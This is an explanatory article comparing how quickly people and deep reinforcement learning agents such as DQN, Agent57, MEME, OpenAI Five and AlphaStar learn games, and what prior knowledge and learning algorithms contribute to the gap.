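# Sample efficiency of humans and deep reinforcement learning agents on Atari games

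## How people and deep networks learned the same Atari games

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers often measure it on video games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, because a person and a program can play the same game from the same screen and be scored on the same scale. Most people learn the basics of an unfamiliar Atari game in a few minutes. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, a program that learned 49 of these games from little more than the pixels and the score. DQN needed about 900 hours of play on each game and still played some of them badly.

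There are two competing explanations for why people need less practice than DQN to learn an Atari game. One is that the brain has a better learning algorithm. The other is that people have a far larger brain than DQN's network and bring prior knowledge to the game, since they understand objects, falling and enemies long before they ever play. Which explanation is right affects how much computation we should expect a machine to need to learn as well as a person. But the size of the gap needs to be examined first, because the evidence for the usual figures is weaker than their precision suggests.

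### How DQN learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, and in Atari games the reward is the change in the score. DQN's network takes in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number for each joystick action. That number, Q(s, a), estimates the future reward from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. DQN takes the action with the highest number, except when it acts at random to try new things. Nearly every action is random early in training, and about one in ten is random later.

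The estimates start out as noise. To improve them, the training procedure compares each one with what happened next. If action a earned reward r and led to situation s′, then Q(s, a) ought to equal

r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions available in s′ and the factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The procedure adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference, and over many rounds the value of scoring a point spreads backwards to the moves that set it up. DQN also keeps its most recent million steps in memory and relearns from random samples of them, 32 at a time after every fourth step, so each moment of play enters the learning about eight times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, the company's own account of DQN, reports that performance deteriorated severely without this replay.

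DQN is model-free, meaning that it learns the value of actions directly, without learning to predict what the game will do. A model-based agent also learns to predict the game and uses those predictions. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so nothing learned in Breakout carried over to Pong. Each network spent part of those 900 hours learning to interpret the screen images.

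### Nine hundred hours against two

Atari games run at 60 frames a second. DQN picks an action, holds it for four frames and picks again, so it makes 15 choices, or steps, per second of play. DeepMind gave the agent 50 million steps per game, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) converts to 200 million frames. (Some descriptions of DQN say 50 million frames because they count only the frames on which it chose an action.) At 60 frames a second, 200 million frames take 926 hours, or more than 38 days of play without a break. Sample efficiency depends on this amount of play, not on how long a computer takes to run it. Van Hasselt's group ran it in about a week on a single graphics processor, since an emulator can run much faster than a console.

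The human figures come from one professional games tester. DeepMind had the tester practise each game for about two hours, then averaged the tester's score over roughly 20 more episodes of at most five minutes each. The tester used the same emulator at normal speed, with the sound off, and could not pause or save. The agent trained on 926 hours of play per game, 463 times as much as the tester. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) round this up to "almost 500 times" in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They add that the tester had probably played some of the games before, so two hours probably understates the human practice. Two hours is 432,000 frames, or 108,000 agent steps, close to the 100,000 steps that the later Atari 100k benchmark allows.

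### Frostbite

Lake and colleagues, who are cognitive scientists, built their comparison around Frostbite, a 1983 game and one of the four that DQN played worst. The player controls Frostbite Bailey, who has to build an igloo before time runs out. Rows of ice floes drift across the water. Jumping on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. Bailey dies if he falls in the water or meets a hazard such as a snow goose or a polar bear. He can pick up fish for extra points. Once the igloo is complete, he has to get back to it and go inside.

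Playing well therefore takes a plan that spans many jumps. The agent earns points for each white floe it lands on, so it is rewarded for reaching sub-goals before it completes the plan. Even so, after the full training time of about 924 hours, DQN's score was below 10% of the tester's.

Later versions of DQN did much better with the same amount of play. Prioritized replay, which revisits surprising moments more often, took the agent to 83% of the tester's score, and a further change to the network's layout took it to 96%. So by 2016 agents came close to the tester's final score on Frostbite, but they still learned much more slowly. Lake and colleagues read three points off the learning curve of the agent with prioritized replay. It reached 46% of the tester's score after 231 hours and 19% after 116 hours. After two hours, when the tester stopped practising, it was still under 3.5%, little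 better than random play, which gets about 1.5%.

Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, then tried the game themselves. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then played in a browser emulator. Ullman scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice, 3,510 after ten and 7,810 after fifteen. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about five minutes, 4,920 after ten to fifteen, and 6,710 after no more than twenty. The tester had averaged 4,335.

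This was an informal test, as Lake and colleagues acknowledge. The players knew what they hoped to find, had seen an expert play, and reported scores from single games, whereas the tester's figure is an average. The players' own averages (about 4,950 and 5,230) are above the tester's, but three games each is weak evidence. The test shows that some adults can do this, but measuring how fast an ordinary newcomer learns would take a larger sample.

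### Fifteen minutes with 127 strangers

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017) had people play four games. An obvious objection to using Frostbite is that anyone can make an agent look slow by choosing a game it is bad at, so they included games the agent is good at. The comparison agent was an improved DQN with prioritized replay. People beat its final score in Frostbite and Venture, and it beats people in Amidar and Stargunner. The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay: 71 for Frostbite, 18 for Venture, 19 for Amidar and 19 for Stargunner. Nobody got a game they had played before. The researchers told players only that they could use the arrow keys and the spacebar. Players had to play for at least 15 minutes and earned $2, plus a bonus of up to $2 for scoring well.

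Players beat the random-play score within the first minute. Within a few minutes, they passed the scores the agent had reached after 46 and 115 hours on all four games, including the two that favoured the agent. They reached the tester's score within the 15 minutes on three of the games, and on Amidar their scores were still rising.

The last of these results is weaker than it looks, because the graph compares each player's highest score so far with the tester's average over whole games, including bad ones. A player who scores 300, then 4,400, then 500 stays at 4,400 on the graph. A player's curve can therefore cross the tester's line even if the player is not as good as the tester.

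Other numbers in the same paper give a more sober picture of Frostbite. The 71 players averaged 356 points in their very first game, and about 1,000 after five minutes, far short of the 3,520 and 4,060 that Ullman and Tenenbaum had at that stage. Those two were not typical beginners. And yet 356 is already striking. DQN's final score on Frostbite in DeepMind's own test works out at about 328 points, so the average recruit, in a first game and without instructions, did about as well as DQN did after 926 hours. (The group also varied what people saw or read before playing, which bears on the question of prior knowledge.)

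Tsividis and colleagues point out that the early part of their learning curves compares people and the agent unfairly, because people start with a working visual system and the agent has to build one from random weights. They therefore compare learning speeds at equal scores. They estimate how many points the agent gains per minute of play at each stage between 10 and 40 million frames of training, then estimate the human gain per minute at the same score on the human curve. By this stage of training the agent has learned enough vision to score some points, so the comparison measures only how quickly each learner improves from an equal position. They could do this for three games, but not for Venture, where people passed the agent's scores at once and there were no equal scores to compare.

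By a rough calculation, the recruits improved at Frostbite several hundred times faster than the agent. Between 116 and 231 hours, the agent rose from 19% to 46% of the tester's score, a gain of some 1,100 points in 115 hours, or about one point every six minutes. The recruits went from 356 to about 1,000 points in roughly five minutes, or more than 100 points a minute. The two ranges of scores overlap only in part, but no plausible correction would eliminate so large a difference.

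Comparing people and agents at the same score removes some of the human head start, but probably not most of it. An agent that has reached 800 points has learned to pick out whatever screen features helped it get there, while a person with that score also knows that a bear is a single solid object that continues to exist, and that games have goals. The comparison shows only that the time agents spend learning to see at the start of training cannot explain the whole gap.

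### The human-normalized score

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers put every game on a common scale with the tester at the top:

human-normalized score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score)

On the normalized scale, random play gets 0 and the tester gets 1, or 100%. For example, *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports Frostbite scores of 66.4 for random play, 4,202.8 for the tester and 157.4 for DQN. DQN's normalized score is therefore (157.4 − 66.4) ÷ (4,202.8 − 66.4), or 91 ÷ 4,136.4, which is 2.2%. The table sets this beside the scores in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015). That paper's own DQN score is three times higher, which shows that two training runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different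 results.

| Player | Practice on Frostbite | Score | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | 66 | 0% |
| DQN in Nair and colleagues | 926 hours | 157 | 2.2% |
| DQN in Wang and colleagues | 926 hours | 496 | 10.4% |
| Double DQN | 926 hours | 1,448 | 33% |
| Double DQN with prioritized replay | 926 hours | 3,510 | 83% |
| The same with a dueling network | 926 hours | 4,038 | 96% |
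| Human tester | about 2 hours | 4,203 | 100% |

These scores come from a test called "human starts", in which the agent takes over at 100 moments sampled from a human professional's games. DeepMind's original test began each game normally, after a short random wait, and DQN scored 6.2% on Frostbite. The harder version is used because an Atari emulator is deterministic, meaning the same moves always produce the same game, so an agent can score well by repeating a sequence that once worked. Across the 49 games, Van Hasselt and colleagues give DQN a median of 93.5% on the original test and 47.5% with human starts, although the second test also allows games of up to 30 minutes, compared with five minutes in the original.

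On the original test, DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's level on 29 of 49 games, so it is often described as "human-level" on those games. In the table that Nair and colleagues published, it reached 100% or more on 23 games.

The formula also gives distorted scores when the tester barely beat random play. With human starts, random play scored −16.0 in Double Dunk and the tester scored −14.4. The formula treats this 1.6-point difference as 100%, so DQN's score of −21.6 becomes −350%. In Video Pinball, the tester scored below random play, so a higher game score produces a lower percentage. In the original test, DQN's 2,539% on Video Pinball helps raise its mean over all games to 241%. Later researchers therefore tend to report the median, or the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of all runs.

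### What "superhuman" means

By 2017 agents scored well above the human tester on many games. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) reported 9,590 points on Frostbite, or 223% on the normalized scale, for an agent that combined six improvements to DQN. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark on every game in the standard set. Researchers routinely call such results superhuman.

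Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found world records for 58 of the 61 games they evaluated. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median record is about 4,400%. The Frostbite record is 454,830 points. If that record is set as 100%, Rainbow's 9,590 points drop from 223% to about 2%, and the tester's 4,335 points drop to just under 1%. Toromanoff and colleagues call the tester's scores a beginner baseline.

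They also proposed a stricter procedure, SABER, in which the emulator repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, making memorized sequences of actions unreliable. Because human record holders played for hours, SABER lets each game run until it ends, unless the agent goes too long without scoring. Under these rules, the best agent in the paper, an extension of Rainbow, got 3.1% of the way from random play to the human record in the median game, and it beat the record on four games.

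Some of that distance reflects stamina, since a tester who has to stop after five minutes cannot score 454,830 at Frostbite, however good they are. The record scale therefore exaggerates the difference in skill. It is also the wrong scale for measuring sample efficiency, because the records don't include how many hours their holders practised. The tester's score is more useful here because it follows a known amount of practice. "Superhuman" in an Atari paper usually means a higher average score than one professional got after about two hours with the game, which is a fair target for an agent that has also played for two hours but a low one for an agent that has played for 926.

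The remaining weakness is that the human scores come from a single tester, and even that tester's published scores vary. For the game Alien, the score is 6,875 in Van Hasselt and colleagues, 6,371 with human starts, and 7,128 in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016). Researchers have used 7,128 as the human reference for Alien ever since, including in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026) and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026).

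Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested a broader sample of people on Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They recruited about 130 people online, deliberately avoiding professional gamers, and assigned each person one of 15 games. The players practised for 10 to 15 minutes, took a 15-minute test, and then spent another 15 minutes on an altered, usually easier version of the same game. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, while the agents' scores mostly fell. However, the study was designed to test adaptation, and it still used expert scores from the Agent57 paper to normalize the agents' scores.

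The Frostbite recruits in the study by Tsividis and colleagues are still a better guide to how fast ordinary newcomers learn. They scored 1,000 points after five minutes, which is 22% on the normalized scale. On Frostbite, the claim that novices match the tester within minutes seems to hold only for novices' best games or for unusually good novices. The average newcomer probably needs longer. People were still far ahead of DQN on Frostbite from the first game, but the recruits' scores suggest that the tester was a better player than the word "beginner" implies.

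Newer benchmarks outside Atari have stopped relying on a single person. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar interactive games, tests ten members of the public on each game. It ranks the people who finish a level by how many actions they took and uses the upper-median player as the baseline (the third of five, for instance). Because this baseline counts actions, it directly measures how much experience a fairly good player needs. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests 21 to 30 college students on each game and compares AI agents with the top one, top three and top five students. These students set a harder standard than a typical player would and, because they were competing for bonuses, probably a much harder one than a single tester with two hours.

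## The case that the brain has a better learning algorithm

For several years after DQN, researchers raised Atari scores largely by having agents play more. By 2020, the best all-round agent needed the equivalent of 41 years of play on one game to match a tester who had practised it for about two hours. People who think the brain has a better learning algorithm can argue from this record that agents with good learning algorithms should not have needed so much experience.

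### Higher scores, more frames

Rainbow trained on 200 million frames per game, the same as DQN. In 2018, DeepMind's Ape-X and R2D2 agents used far more because they ran many copies of a game at once and trained a single network on all the experience. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives 22.8 billion frames for Ape-X, 37.5 billion for R2D2 and 20 billion for MuZero, the agent it introduces. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEME, a more sample-efficient successor to Agent57, and gives 90 billion frames for Agent57.

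| Agent | Frames per game | The same in playing time | Median human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow (2017) | 200 million | 926 hours | 231% |
| Ape-X (2018) | 22.8 billion | 12 years | 434% |
| R2D2 (2018) | 37.5 billion | 20 years | 1,921% |
| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 11 years | 2,041% |
| MuZero Reanalyze (2019) | 200 million | 926 hours | 731% |
| Agent57 (2020) | 90 billion | 48 years | 1,933% |
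| MEME (2022) | 1 billion | 193 days | 1,185% |

Between Rainbow and R2D2, the median score rose about eightfold while the amount of play rose 188-fold. Two versions of MuZero show the same tradeoff. MuZero is model-based, meaning that it learns to predict the reward, the value of a situation and the best move, and it searches through imagined moves before each real one. The Reanalyze version learns more from each game by going back over old play with its latest network. It used a hundredth of the full version's frames and got a little over a third of its median score.

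Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report in *Agent57* that their agent outscored the human tester on 51 of the 57 standard games within 5 billion frames, or 2.6 years of play. The last six took much longer. In games like Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before scoring, so random play almost never finds a reward to learn from. Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames. The game gives its reward only at the end of a run, with five seconds added for every missed gate, and the agent has to connect that one number to a turn it took long before.

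The tester was also excellent at Skiing. Random play scores −17,098 and a perfect run scores −3,272. The tester scored −4,337, which is 92% of the way from random to perfect. The well-known figure of 41 years therefore comes from a single, very awkward game with an unusually high human score to beat.

MEME passed the tester on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 1,800 hours. Agent57 needed 200 times as many frames, comparing each agent's slowest game. When the agents are compared on the same game, the median ratio was 35, ranging from 9 in Road Runner to 721 in Skiing. Most of the improvement came from fixes to ordinary Q-learning. Agent57 computes its learning targets with an older, frozen copy of its network, which slows the spread of new information. MEME uses the current network and skips updates that would push its estimates too far from those of an older copy. Removing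 this change hurt performance more than removing any other. MEME also trains all 32 of its playing styles on every piece of experience, while Agent57 trains only the style that collected it.

This result shows how wasteful Agent57's algorithm was, and 1,800 hours is still 900 times the tester's practice. But Kapturowski and colleagues reduced the training time by refining the family of methods that DQN belongs to, without copying the brain. If two years of refinement can cut training time by a factor of 200, a large remaining gap is weak evidence that closing it requires a different kind of algorithm.

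There is more direct evidence that learning rules better than the ones people have designed exist. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) used a computer to search for a learning rule. Agents learned toy tasks under a candidate rule, and an outer procedure adjusted the rule so that later agents would learn better. The resulting rule included a substitute for the value estimates that DQN relies on, and it worked passably on Atari games, which were not used in the search. In October 2025, Oh, Farquhar and others published a successor in *Nature*, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. They found its rule, Disco57, by having agents play the 57 Atari games, and it outscored the existing hand-designed rules on those games. This supports the case for undiscovered algorithms, although a fair count of Disco57's experience has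 to include all the play used to find the rule.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

The largest totals come from two competitive strategy games. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. According to OpenAI (2019), the system had played about 45,000 years of games against itself, at an average of 250 years a day, which implies 180 days of training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) also gives 180 days.

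Some accounts of OpenAI's Dota 2 bot count each of the five heroes on its team separately, which multiplies its playing time by five. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that an earlier version played 180 years of games a day, or 900 years counted this way. The lower figure is the better measure of experience, because copies of one network control all five heroes and receive nearly identical information.

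In BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk*, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, assumed that a professional practises for at least 12,000 hours. In PC Games Insider, he assumed up to 20,000. At 8,766 hours a year, 45,000 years of training is 394 million hours, or 20,000 to 33,000 times a professional's practice.

Much of that play was overhead. OpenAI kept changing the network and the supported rules during the ten-month project, carrying over what the agent had learned each time. It then trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. Rerun used about 20% as much compute and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If the amount of play shrank in proportion, Rerun needed about 9,000 years of play.

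OpenAI Five also played a reduced game. It could use only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. The network received about 16,000 numbers describing what a player could see, instead of the screen image. It therefore spent none of those 45,000 years learning to interpret images, which makes the total stronger evidence that the algorithm learns inefficiently.

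AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, is harder to count because DeepMind trained twelve agents in parallel, playing against one another and against frozen older versions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained each one for 44 days. Each agent's learning process handled about 50,000 steps a second and used every step twice, so about 25,000 were new. A step covers 0.369 seconds of game time on average. The experience of one agent was therefore

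25,000 × 0.369 × 44 days ≈ 406,000 days ≈ 1,100 years

and the twelve together had about 13,300 years. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *we spoke to google about their ai*, Vinyals estimated roughly 200 years, which looks low even for a single agent. The table compares all these figures with Brockman's 12,000 to 20,000 hours, which are a stand-in in the case of StarCraft.

| System | Years of play | Hours | Multiple of a professional's practice |
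|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 | 394 million | 20,000 to 33,000 |
| Rerun (rough estimate) | 9,000 | 79 million | 4,000 to 6,600 |
| AlphaStar, all twelve agents | 13,300 | 117 million | 5,800 to 9,700 |
| AlphaStar, one agent | 1,100 | 9.7 million | 490 to 810 |
| AlphaStar, Vinyals's estimate | 200 | 1.8 million | 90 to 150 |

A single agent is the right unit for comparing AlphaStar with one person, because human professionals also improve by playing opponents who have practised for years, and those opponents' years are not counted as the professionals' own practice. The total training needed to produce AlphaStar is the sum over all twelve agents.

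The table leaves out the human games AlphaStar learned from. Before playing any games itself, the network learned to imitate 971,000 of them, which at ten minutes each is another 18 years of play. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players, and reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8%. DeepMind (2019) says AlphaStar played on the same maps and under the same conditions as human players, with a cap on how fast it could act.

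The agent barely learned without the human games. Vinyals and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment with one map and one of the three playable races. The version that made full use of human data reached a rating of 1,540, compared with 149 for the version that used none and 418 for StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent. These runs were limited to 10 billion steps, more than a century of play. This is probably the best evidence in either game for a weakness in the algorithm, because trial and error on that scale failed to find even basic strategies, but it does not show how a person would do without any prior knowledge of games or battles.

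### Cheap play

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that the teams were trying to reach the highest possible level of play and had little reason to limit experience, since simulated games were easy to generate. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues left data efficiency to future research, and OpenAI named reducing the amount of experience as a next challenge. In a 2021 discussion with fellow AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano doubted that DeepMind had optimized MuZero for learning from very little play. The totals therefore reflect how much experience these teams chose to use, which may be far more than deep reinforcement learning needs. When researchers later capped play at two hours per game, agents such as EfficientZero came much closer to the tester.

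Still, reusing data alone would have only slightly reduced the amount of play OpenAI needed. Training on each piece of experience two or three times would have cut the new play required per update to a half or a third, but Berner and colleagues found that it also roughly doubled the number of updates the network needed. With eight uses, the agent might never have become competent. DQN depends on about that much reuse, which suggests that the limit came from OpenAI's training method rather than from deep reinforcement learning in general.

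### Taking on a new goal

Lake and colleagues argue that people learn a game by building a causal model of it, an understanding of what makes things happen, and then using the model to plan. This argument does not depend on counting hours of play. A Frostbite player with such a model can immediately pursue a new goal. Lake and colleagues give the examples of getting the lowest possible score, dying as quickly as possible, collecting as many fish as possible, and touching every floe exactly once.

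DQN needs a new reward and more training to pursue a new goal in Frostbite. It cannot go after only the fish, because the values it learns combine points from fish with points from ice floes. It also cannot reliably lose on purpose by choosing the action with the lowest value, because each value assumes the best possible play afterwards.

Learning a model seems to make learning more efficient, but whether the model helps with a new goal depends on what it represents. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with a model-free one on Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned much more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Yet MuZero's model only has to predict rewards, values and good moves for the original goal. It doesn't need to track anything that doesn't affect the score, so it could easily lack the information that a new goal requires. Lake and colleagues have in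 mind a model of the game itself, which would serve any goal.

The new-goals argument is persuasive about what people know after learning a game, but less so about how they learned it. Lake and colleagues offer the Frostbite goals as examples and do not measure how well people achieve them. They also count infants' understanding of solid objects and of other people's intentions among the ingredients of fast learning, and they leave open whether this understanding is innate or learned. A player who already has it might build a good causal model of Frostbite with a fairly ordinary learning algorithm.

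### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet discovered. He thinks a machine with the right algorithm could be trained from scratch to human level, and then run, on roughly one consumer gaming graphics card.

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with the millions of miles used to develop a self-driving car, because the teenager has years of other experience. But he argues that a fair comparison also favours the brain. Suppose a company gave a general-purpose learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. No known algorithm could then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, the car companies would have used it, because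 that would have been far easier than what they did.

He also points to people blind from birth. By his rough estimate, vision makes up nearly all the data the senses send to the brain, yet blind people are just as capable at anything that doesn't require sight. This counts against the idea that people learn quickly because their senses have supplied them with so much data.

The driving argument shows that nobody has a working version of such an algorithm, but it is less clear that a new kind of algorithm is needed. Companies may not have found the right way to combine existing methods, or may not be able to afford to run them at the scale of a human upbringing. Byrnes rejects the cost explanation, but the absence of a product doesn't show which explanation is right.

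Byrnes has said that his low estimate of the computing power needed rests mainly on his view of what computations the brain performs and how much processing they take. He considers sample efficiency relevant but secondary, so showing that the Atari gap came entirely from prior knowledge would remove only minor support for his estimate.

### From experience to compute

Sample efficiency affects the cost of training through a simple relation:

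training compute ≈ compute per second of experience × seconds of experience

Two reports from 2020 supply figures for a person. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain. Ajeya Cotra, in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, took a human upbringing to last about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. Multiplying them gives

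10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

for a machine that learns as efficiently as a person. A machine that does the same amount of computing per second but needs 500 times the experience, roughly DQN's disadvantage against the tester, would need 5 × 10^26. If the brain's advantage is an algorithm that engineers could copy, they could hope to avoid that factor of 500.

However, the calculation holds compute per second fixed, and actual agents differ enormously in how much they use. Berner and colleagues put OpenAI Five's training at 770 petaflop/s-days, which is 6.7 × 10^22 operations. Over 45,000 years of play, that is about 5 × 10^10 operations per second of Dota, about 20,000 times less than Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 for the brain. At 10^15 operations per second, a professional's 12,000 hours of practice come to 4.3 × 10^22 operations. The professional and OpenAI Five therefore used similar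 amounts of computation on Dota, although OpenAI Five played about 33,000 times as long.

That near-tie depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. Carlsmith's central range is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. At the low end, the professional used about 1/150 as much computation as OpenAI Five to learn Dota, and at the high end about 65 times as much.

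## The case that people's advantage is prior knowledge and brain size

An adult who tries Frostbite for the first time already knows how objects move and roughly what a player is supposed to do in a game, while DQN's network starts from random weights. If their tasks differ this much, comparing DQN's 926 hours with a person's two is weak evidence about which has the better learning algorithm.

Lake and colleagues themselves argue that prior knowledge gives people an advantage. They want to identify what people bring to a new game so that engineers can give machines the same knowledge. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap this knowledge explains, and whether an existing learning algorithm would learn quickly if it started with the same knowledge.

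### Games with the clues removed

Tsividis and colleagues also varied what newcomers to Frostbite saw or read. One group played with the birds, fish, crabs and clams blurred into coloured smudges. Another read the game's original manual first. A third watched an 86-second recording of a fairly good game by an earlier player.

| Condition | Players | Average score in first game | 95% confidence interval |
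|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred objects | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched another player | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Blurring made no significant difference to players' scores. Tsividis and colleagues conclude that knowing about particular things, such as birds, hardly helps. A bird might be food or a threat, and the birds in Frostbite push the player around, which real birds of that size couldn't do. They credit more general assumptions, such as that the world is made of objects whose properties a player can discover by trying them. But the intervals are wide enough that blurring could have lowered scores by about 200 points, more than half the normal average, without the test detecting it.

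Reading the manual raised first scores fivefold. Unlike players who watched the recording, those who read the manual had no moves to copy, so they probably used the description to build a model of the game. That fits Lake and colleagues' account of how people learn. Building such a model from a manual also takes a lot of prior knowledge, because a reader has to know English and what an igloo is.

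Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, hid much more and found much larger effects. They built a game in the style of Montezuma's Revenge. The player climbs ladders past spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door, where the game gives its only reward. They also made altered versions and recruited 120 new people to play each one.

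| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Screen rotated, so things fall sideways | about 3 | more | more |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more | more |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space filled with ladder-like textures | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
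| Misleading pictures (spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textured space, and every platform looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual clues masked together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

When everything was masked, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the level. So many quit that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the 20-minute average probably understates how hard the game was.

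To check whether the altered screens were simply harder to make out, Dubey and colleagues trained an agent on a smaller version of the game, since the full one was too hard for it. The agent earned extra reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict. Plain blocks, decoys and textured space made no significant difference to it, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole screen, so even an agent with random weights starts with one useful assumption.

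The two studies hid different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict between them. Blurring a bird hides what the object is, but players can still see an object and go touch it. Dubey's decoys hid which things were objects at all, and this slowed people far more than plain blocks did.

That doesn't explain everything, because replacing objects with plain blocks also hides only their identity, yet it more than doubled the time players took. Identity probably mattered more in Dubey's game, where players who see a key and a door can work out what to do and in which order. Nearly everyone reached the key first in the original, but only 42 of 120 players did so with plain blocks. In the blurred Frostbite, players could still recognize the water, the ice floes and the igloo, which reveal the goal.

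Replacing the pictures in the smaller game with uninformative ones narrowed the gap between people and the agent but did not close it. With the original pictures, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million, a ratio of roughly 1,300. With the uninformative pictures, people needed 6,500 key presses, and the ratio fell to about 600. The harshest masking of the larger game slowed people about 11-fold. If it slowed them as much in the smaller game, the agent would still need more than 100 times their experience.

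This rough figure does not measure the brain's algorithm, because even the most confused players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard themselves, even after playing hundreds of games on an earlier version. The masking experiments therefore give a minimum for what prior knowledge contributes, and the true contribution could be much larger.

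### EMPA

The opposite experiment is to give a machine the knowledge and see how fast it learns. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did this with an agent called EMPA in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen, their positions and which of them have touched, rather than pixels. It also assumes from the start that objects come in types, that some of them chase or flee, that things happen when objects touch, and that a game ends when the last object of some type disappears.

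What EMPA has to learn is the rules of the particular game. It does so by Bayesian inference, which means weighing each possible set of rules θ by how well it predicts what has happened so far:

p(θ | play so far) ∝ p(play so far | θ) × p(θ)

If the player's block touches a red block and the red block vanishes, EMPA assigns zero probability to every set of rules in which red blocks survive that contact. It assumes that the same contact always has the same effect, so one collision can establish a rule for every red block in the game. It then plans moves to bring together pairs of objects it hasn't yet observed touching. Once it has learned enough, it searches through simulated moves for a way to win.

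Bayesians usually express prior knowledge through p(θ), but EMPA gives every set of rules the same starting probability. Its prior knowledge lies in the limits on which rules it can consider. With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games, but 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one if each answer rules out half of those remaining. DQN, by comparison, has about 1.7 million weights to adjust.

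The researchers tested EMPA on 90 simple games, each with four to six levels, and had 20 people play each one. Both the people and the machines saw only plain coloured blocks. People still usually finished within 1,000 actions, which is further evidence that they can learn quickly without recognizing what things are. The efficiency score combined the share of levels completed with the number completed per action. EMPA scored between one-tenth and ten times the human score on 79 of the 90 games, and beat people on about two-thirds of them. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

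People who credit prior knowledge see this as strong support, because Bayesian inference and search are old techniques, and with the right starting assumptions they roughly matched human learning speed. Others object that EMPA is not a deep network, so its results don't show that deep learning would be fast with the same knowledge. EMPA's performance also depends heavily on how it explores and plans. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random moves, or removed its planning shortcuts, it failed about as many games as Double DQN.

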